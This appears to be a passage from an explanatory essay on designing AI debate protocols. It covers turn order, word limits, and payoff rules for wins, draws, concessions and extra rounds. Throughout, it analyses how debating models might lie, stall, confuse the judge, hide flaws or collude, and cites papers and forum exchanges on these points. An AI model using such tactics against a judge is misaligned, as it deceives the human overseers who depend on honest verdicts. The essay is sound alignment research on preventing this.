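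*Giving the last speech to the side with the burden of proof* means, in these experiments, letting Alice, the proposer, answer Bob, the critic. This makes up for Bob's freedom to adapt, and it helped when the judge was weak. The formal proofs in Arcadia Alignment's experiment show the risk that a proposer with a wrong answer can explain away a sound objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that, in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the proposer bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. By that standard, Bob should speak last as long as he doesn't win every debate.

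*Length limits* have the best evidence, since DeepMind's debates collapsed without one. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A limit restricts explanation as well as padding. Some mistakes take 300 words to explain to a judge who knows less mathematics than the debaters, and an honest critic who finds one may do better to complain about something simpler. Bob's private reasoning has no limit, so he can search for an error as long as he likes, but he can't always fit the explanation into his speech.

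*Swapping the order* cancels a judge's preference for a position. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the speeches in each round were simultaneous, so the researchers could show the judge every debate in both orders. If a judge always prefers the side that comes second, each side wins once and the result is a tie. Swapping doubles the amount of judging, and a tie doesn't show which side is right. When speeches alternate, the second already contains answers to the first, so the debaters have to repeat the debate in the other order. Neither method corrects for rhetoric, which a debater can use from either position.

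### What competitive debating adds

School and university debating has tried most of these rules with competitors who badly want to win. In Lincoln–Douglas debate, an American format with one speaker on each side, the side that defends the motion speaks both first and last. To keep this fair, the rules give each side 13 minutes in total but allow the defender only four minutes to answer a seven-minute attack and three minutes for the closing speech. AI debates could copy this by letting Alice speak last but keeping her final speech short. No experiment seems to have tried this, since DeepMind held critiques and replies to the same limit.

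Many formats also bar new arguments from the closing speeches. Judges can enforce this only if they have followed every speech closely, and debaters learn to hint at an argument early so that they can develop it later. The rule therefore rewards vague hints in the opening speech, whereas cross-examination is meant to make debaters commit to clear positions.

The best-known failure is fast speaking in American policy debate. Unanswered arguments usually stand and every speech has a time limit, so debaters began talking faster to fit in more arguments, until outsiders could not follow many of the rounds. Organisers started new formats instead of fixing the old one. They introduced Lincoln–Douglas around 1980, partly as a slower alternative, but fast speaking spread there too. In 2002 they started Public Forum, which was meant for judges without training.

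This history shows more about how rules fail than about how to write good ones. Debaters can't beat a word limit by talking faster, but a model can pack more accusations into 100 words, much as policy debaters packed more arguments into eight minutes. The successes of competitive debating carry over less well. Organisers assign the sides, often by coin toss, and consider a motion fair if each side wins about half the time. In AI debate, an even split of wins would tell the designers nothing about which answers were true.

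## Payoffs for draws, concessions and extra rounds

Debaters may play differently depending on how the designer rewards a given verdict. Suppose the judge finishes the holiday debate 75% confident in Alice's answer. Under a win-or-lose payoff, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets −1, as if the judge had been certain. Under a payoff proportional to confidence, each debater gets 2p − 1, where p is the judge's probability for that debater's answer, so Alice gets 0.5 and Bob gets −0.5. Bowman described a payoff of the second kind, where a 75% verdict gives the winner a small reward and the loser a small penalty.

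Both payoffs are zero-sum, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues require in their definition of a debate game.

### Winning narrowly or clearly

The difference matters most to a debater who is behind. Suppose the judge gives Bob's answer a 40% chance and Bob has one turn left. He could make a wild accusation that is equally likely to raise this to 55% or cut it to 5%.

| Bob's last turn | Win-or-lose payoff | Confidence payoff |
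|---|---|---|
| Says nothing more | −1 | −0.2 |
| Makes the accusation | 0 on average | −0.4 on average |

Under the win-or-lose payoff, Bob should gamble, because he gets the same payoff for a narrow loss as for a crushing one. Under the confidence payoff, the gamble makes him worse off. The confidence payoff also gives Alice a reason to keep explaining her answer after she has moved ahead, and it rewards an untrained debater for moving the judge from 20% to 40%. But it is only as reliable as the judge's probabilities, and a debater can gain by making the judge overconfident.

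*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared three rewards based on the judge's confidence: the confidence itself, its logarithm, and the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 89% to 99% adds as much reward as a rise from 50% to 60% when the reward is the confidence itself, but about six times as much when it is the logarithm of the odds. After one iteration of training, all three rewards produced debaters that won significantly more often than debaters trained only on which of two speeches the judge had preferred. These wins are evidence that using the judge's confidence helps debaters learn to persuade, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate.

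### The case for zero-sum payoffs

A designer may want to discourage confusing debates by making both sides lose when the judge can't decide. Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that this would probably break the method. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's answer. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

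Suppose Alice starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the flaw raises it to 55% in debates where the judge isn't confused. With 10% of debates ending in confusion, Alice wins 49.5% of all debates and Bob wins 40.5%. The table shows the average payoffs when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| Alice's choice | A confused judge means a draw | A confused judge means both lose |
|---|---|---|
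| Says nothing about the flaw | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Points out the flaw | Alice 0.09, Bob −0.09 | Alice −0.01, Bob −0.19 |

Alice points out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but if it means that both lose, she does slightly better by staying silent, and the judge never hears that Bob's answer is fatally flawed. Bob has the same reason to stay silent about hard-to-explain flaws in Alice's answer. With these numbers, Alice would still speak up if her starting chance were below 45%, because she would have less to lose.

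Kovařík had the same worry about rewarding both debaters when both propose good answers. He thought any departure from zero-sum payoffs would likely make debaters weigh exposing a flaw against the total reward they share. To test a proposed change, he suggested imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and looking for a conflict of interest. He accepted that other payoffs might suit debates with other purposes, but not debates meant to check whether an AI system's answer is safe.

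### Demski's running score

Demski reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. When a single verdict at the end decides everything, a debater whose argument has failed has nothing to lose by inventing another reply, so he proposed scoring every turn:

- The judge assesses each new statement on the assumption that nobody will refute it.
- If the statement seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.
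- If the speaker concedes or says something unconvincing, the speaker gets 0.
- Points add up until the debate stops, which happens at random or when neither side has more to say.

In his example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first debater, Alice, suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The judge is convinced, so Bob has 1 point and Alice has −2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, which leaves both debaters on −1. Bob then concedes. He loses no more points by doing so, but he doesn't get back the 2 he has already lost.

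Suppose Bob can think of a false objection that the judge will accept at first. He gains 1 point now and loses 2 if Alice later refutes it. If the probability of refutation is q, his average gain is

1 − 2q,

which is positive only when q is below one half. If a refuted argument cost just 1 point, his average gain would be 1 − q, and lying would pay unless refutation were certain.

q also depends on how often debates stop early. If the debate has a 20% chance of ending before Alice can reply, and she refutes 60% of Bob's false objections when she can, q is 48%. Lying then benefits Bob slightly, even though Alice refutes most of the false objections she has time to answer.

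Because the score is a running total, past losses don't affect what a debater should do next, and Bob has the same reason to be honest at −6 as at 0. The running score may also simplify training, since the reward for a statement depends only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next statement. Neither debater needs to lie, so the designer could penalise both for any lies detected by a tool for inspecting the models. In a zero-sum debate between different answers, at least one debater has to defend a wrong answer, so such a penalty might stop that debater from learning to argue.

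### Shah's objection

The scoring rule has the weakness Kovařík warned about. Every successful objection gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so their combined score falls by 1. Honest objections carry the same risk as false ones. If Bob can find a convincing false reply more than half the time, Alice loses on average by trying to expose his lie, and she should concede instead.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the case where the first debater lies and the second says nothing for fear of losing 2 points. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". The designers might not notice the problem, because under Demski's rule honest debaters also concede quickly when there is nothing to object to. Short debates also give the models little practice at refuting lies.

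Shah argued more broadly that the new score doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. If honest arguments eventually reach a point where no dishonest reply is convincing, an honest debater makes the last convincing argument in any debate that is long enough, and an ordinary zero-sum payoff already makes honesty the best strategy. Bob may keep arguing to the end, but this doesn't help him win. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no way of scoring the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

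Demski conceded that his argument for abandoning zero-sum payoffs needed "some pretty weird assumptions" under which debate looked doomed anyway, and he added a note to his essay saying he hadn't given much of an argument for the change. He still thought false replies might always exist but be harder to find during training than true ones. But if so, liars should often run out of replies under a zero-sum payoff too, so the extra penalty would add little. Zero-sum payoffs therefore remain the better-supported choice, although the argument between Demski and Shah was entirely theoretical.

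### Paying for another round

Demski's score does not penalize a false claim made in the last turn. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky described a different remedy, which he credited to Barnes and Christiano's work in 2020. Either debater can give up some of its reward to continue the debate for another round. If both want to continue, a random draw decides which one gives up the reward.

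In the debate about the sum of eight numbers, Bob used his final turn to claim that the first half added up to 36. Suppose this would leave Alice with a 40% chance of winning, but an extra round would let her split that half, expose the error and raise her chance to 90%. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the extra round raises her expected score by 1, so she should accept a fee of 0.1 for it. In general, she should accept a fee of c if the round raises her chance of winning by more than c/2. If Bob expects her to request the round, he has much less reason to make the false claim.

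The designer has to set the fee carefully, because the honest debater may be the one charged. Tracing an error through a list of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. If Alice had to request them all at 0.1 points each, her fees would total 2 points, the entire difference between winning and losing. At 0.01 each they would total only 0.2, but Bob could also prolong the debate for a small fee.

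If debaters bought extra rounds with points carried over from earlier debates, a liar who started with more points could keep buying rounds after their opponent had run out. The designer can avoid this by taking the fee from the current debate's reward and giving both sides the same spending limit.

It is harder to stop a more confident liar from gaining an advantage. If Bob expects another round to raise his chance of winning from 40% to 60%, he should accept a penalty of up to 0.4 to get it. He may expect this because he has a good argument, or because he has learned that longer debates wear the judge down. Alice may know that his claim is false but let the debate end because she doubts that she can explain why. Accepting the penalty shows that a debater expects to change the verdict, so the judge shouldn't treat it as evidence that the debater is right. An extra round can also help a wrong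 answer, as replies did for the formal proofs in Arcadia Alignment's experiment.

### Whether to reward a concession

A debater with a win-or-lose payoff has no reason to concede the whole debate, since it loses 1 point whether it concedes or is defeated, and continuing might produce a win. Elasky made this point about debates between a proposer and a critic, saying that concessions make little sense without a reward. Under the 2019 rules, though, a debater can concede a single objection and still win.

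Suppose the designer sets the payoff for losing at −1 and the payoff for conceding at −0.8. Bob should then concede when his chance of winning is below 10%, because his average payoff from continuing would be below −0.8. If Alice receives 0.8 instead of 1 when Bob concedes, the payoffs are still zero-sum, so the two debaters gain nothing as a pair from ending early.

Rewarding concessions would save time on hopeless arguments, but it doesn't distinguish a weak case from one that is hard to explain. Alice might be right about a subtle flaw and still think she has only an 8% chance of convincing the judge, so she would also do better to concede. A larger reward would produce more concessions of both kinds, and the judge would learn less from each one.

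*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses nearly the opposite payoff to model people who dislike changing their minds. Each debater has a view on several statements and receives

w × (number of correct views at the end) − (number of changes of view).

A debater who corrects one mistake gains w points and loses 1, so the correction raises the debater's score only if w is greater than 1. If w is lower, the debater scores higher by staying wrong. The designer of an AI debate can't simply choose a high w, because counting the correct views requires knowing the answers the debate is supposed to find.

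### What a debater gains by forcing a draw

If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the stalling tactics that worried Barnes and colleagues benefit any debater who expects to lose more often than win. A liar with a 20% chance of winning averages −0.6 from a full debate, so forcing a draw gains 0.6 points. The designer can change the value of a draw, but every option has a drawback.

| Result of a draw | Effect on the debaters |
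|---|---|
| Both get 0 | The debater who expects to lose gains by stalling |
| The challenger wins | The challenger can defeat true claims by stalling |
| The defender wins | The defender can protect false claims by stalling |
| Both lose | Stalling gains nothing, but debaters avoid pointing out flaws that might confuse the judge |

The judge can also control the length of the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments with New York University's debating team that used this rule. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score rewarded honest probabilities and fell as the debate grew longer. This gave debaters a reason to be concise, since an impatient judge might end the debate.

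This limits stalling by delay, but a debater can still stall by confusing the judge. The debaters' scores depended on the judge's final probabilities, so a liar who would have ended on 20% after a clear debate gains if a confused judge stops at 50%. Penalties for extra rounds don't prevent this either, since a debater can present a huge argument in a single turn.

Once debate is in use, a draw at least doesn't endorse a false answer, which is why Bowman accepted undecided debates. During training, however, if Bob could force a draw against every answer, Alice would get 0 whether she was right or wrong, so she would learn nothing from the result.

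### Debaters who want something other than to win

All these payoffs assume that the debaters want to win. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, states this assumption and shows how much a designer can do with it. In one case, a politician listening to two economists announces that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of the name is irrelevant to the decision, but the economist with more supporting examples is more likely to have one that fits. The rule works only if both economists care enough about winning to look for such examples.

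Even a slight preference about the outcome can affect which answer debaters give. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who mainly want the person to choose their answer but slightly prefer that the person be wrong. When there are two possible answers and the true one is slightly easier to support, the debaters in equilibrium all give the right answer if their number is even and the wrong answer if it is odd.

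According to Kovařík's comments on his essay, making sure that an AI system wants only to win by argument is a separate problem that arises for any advanced AI. No payoff within the debate can rule out collusion, as in Maher's model, or control debaters whose aims lie outside the debate.
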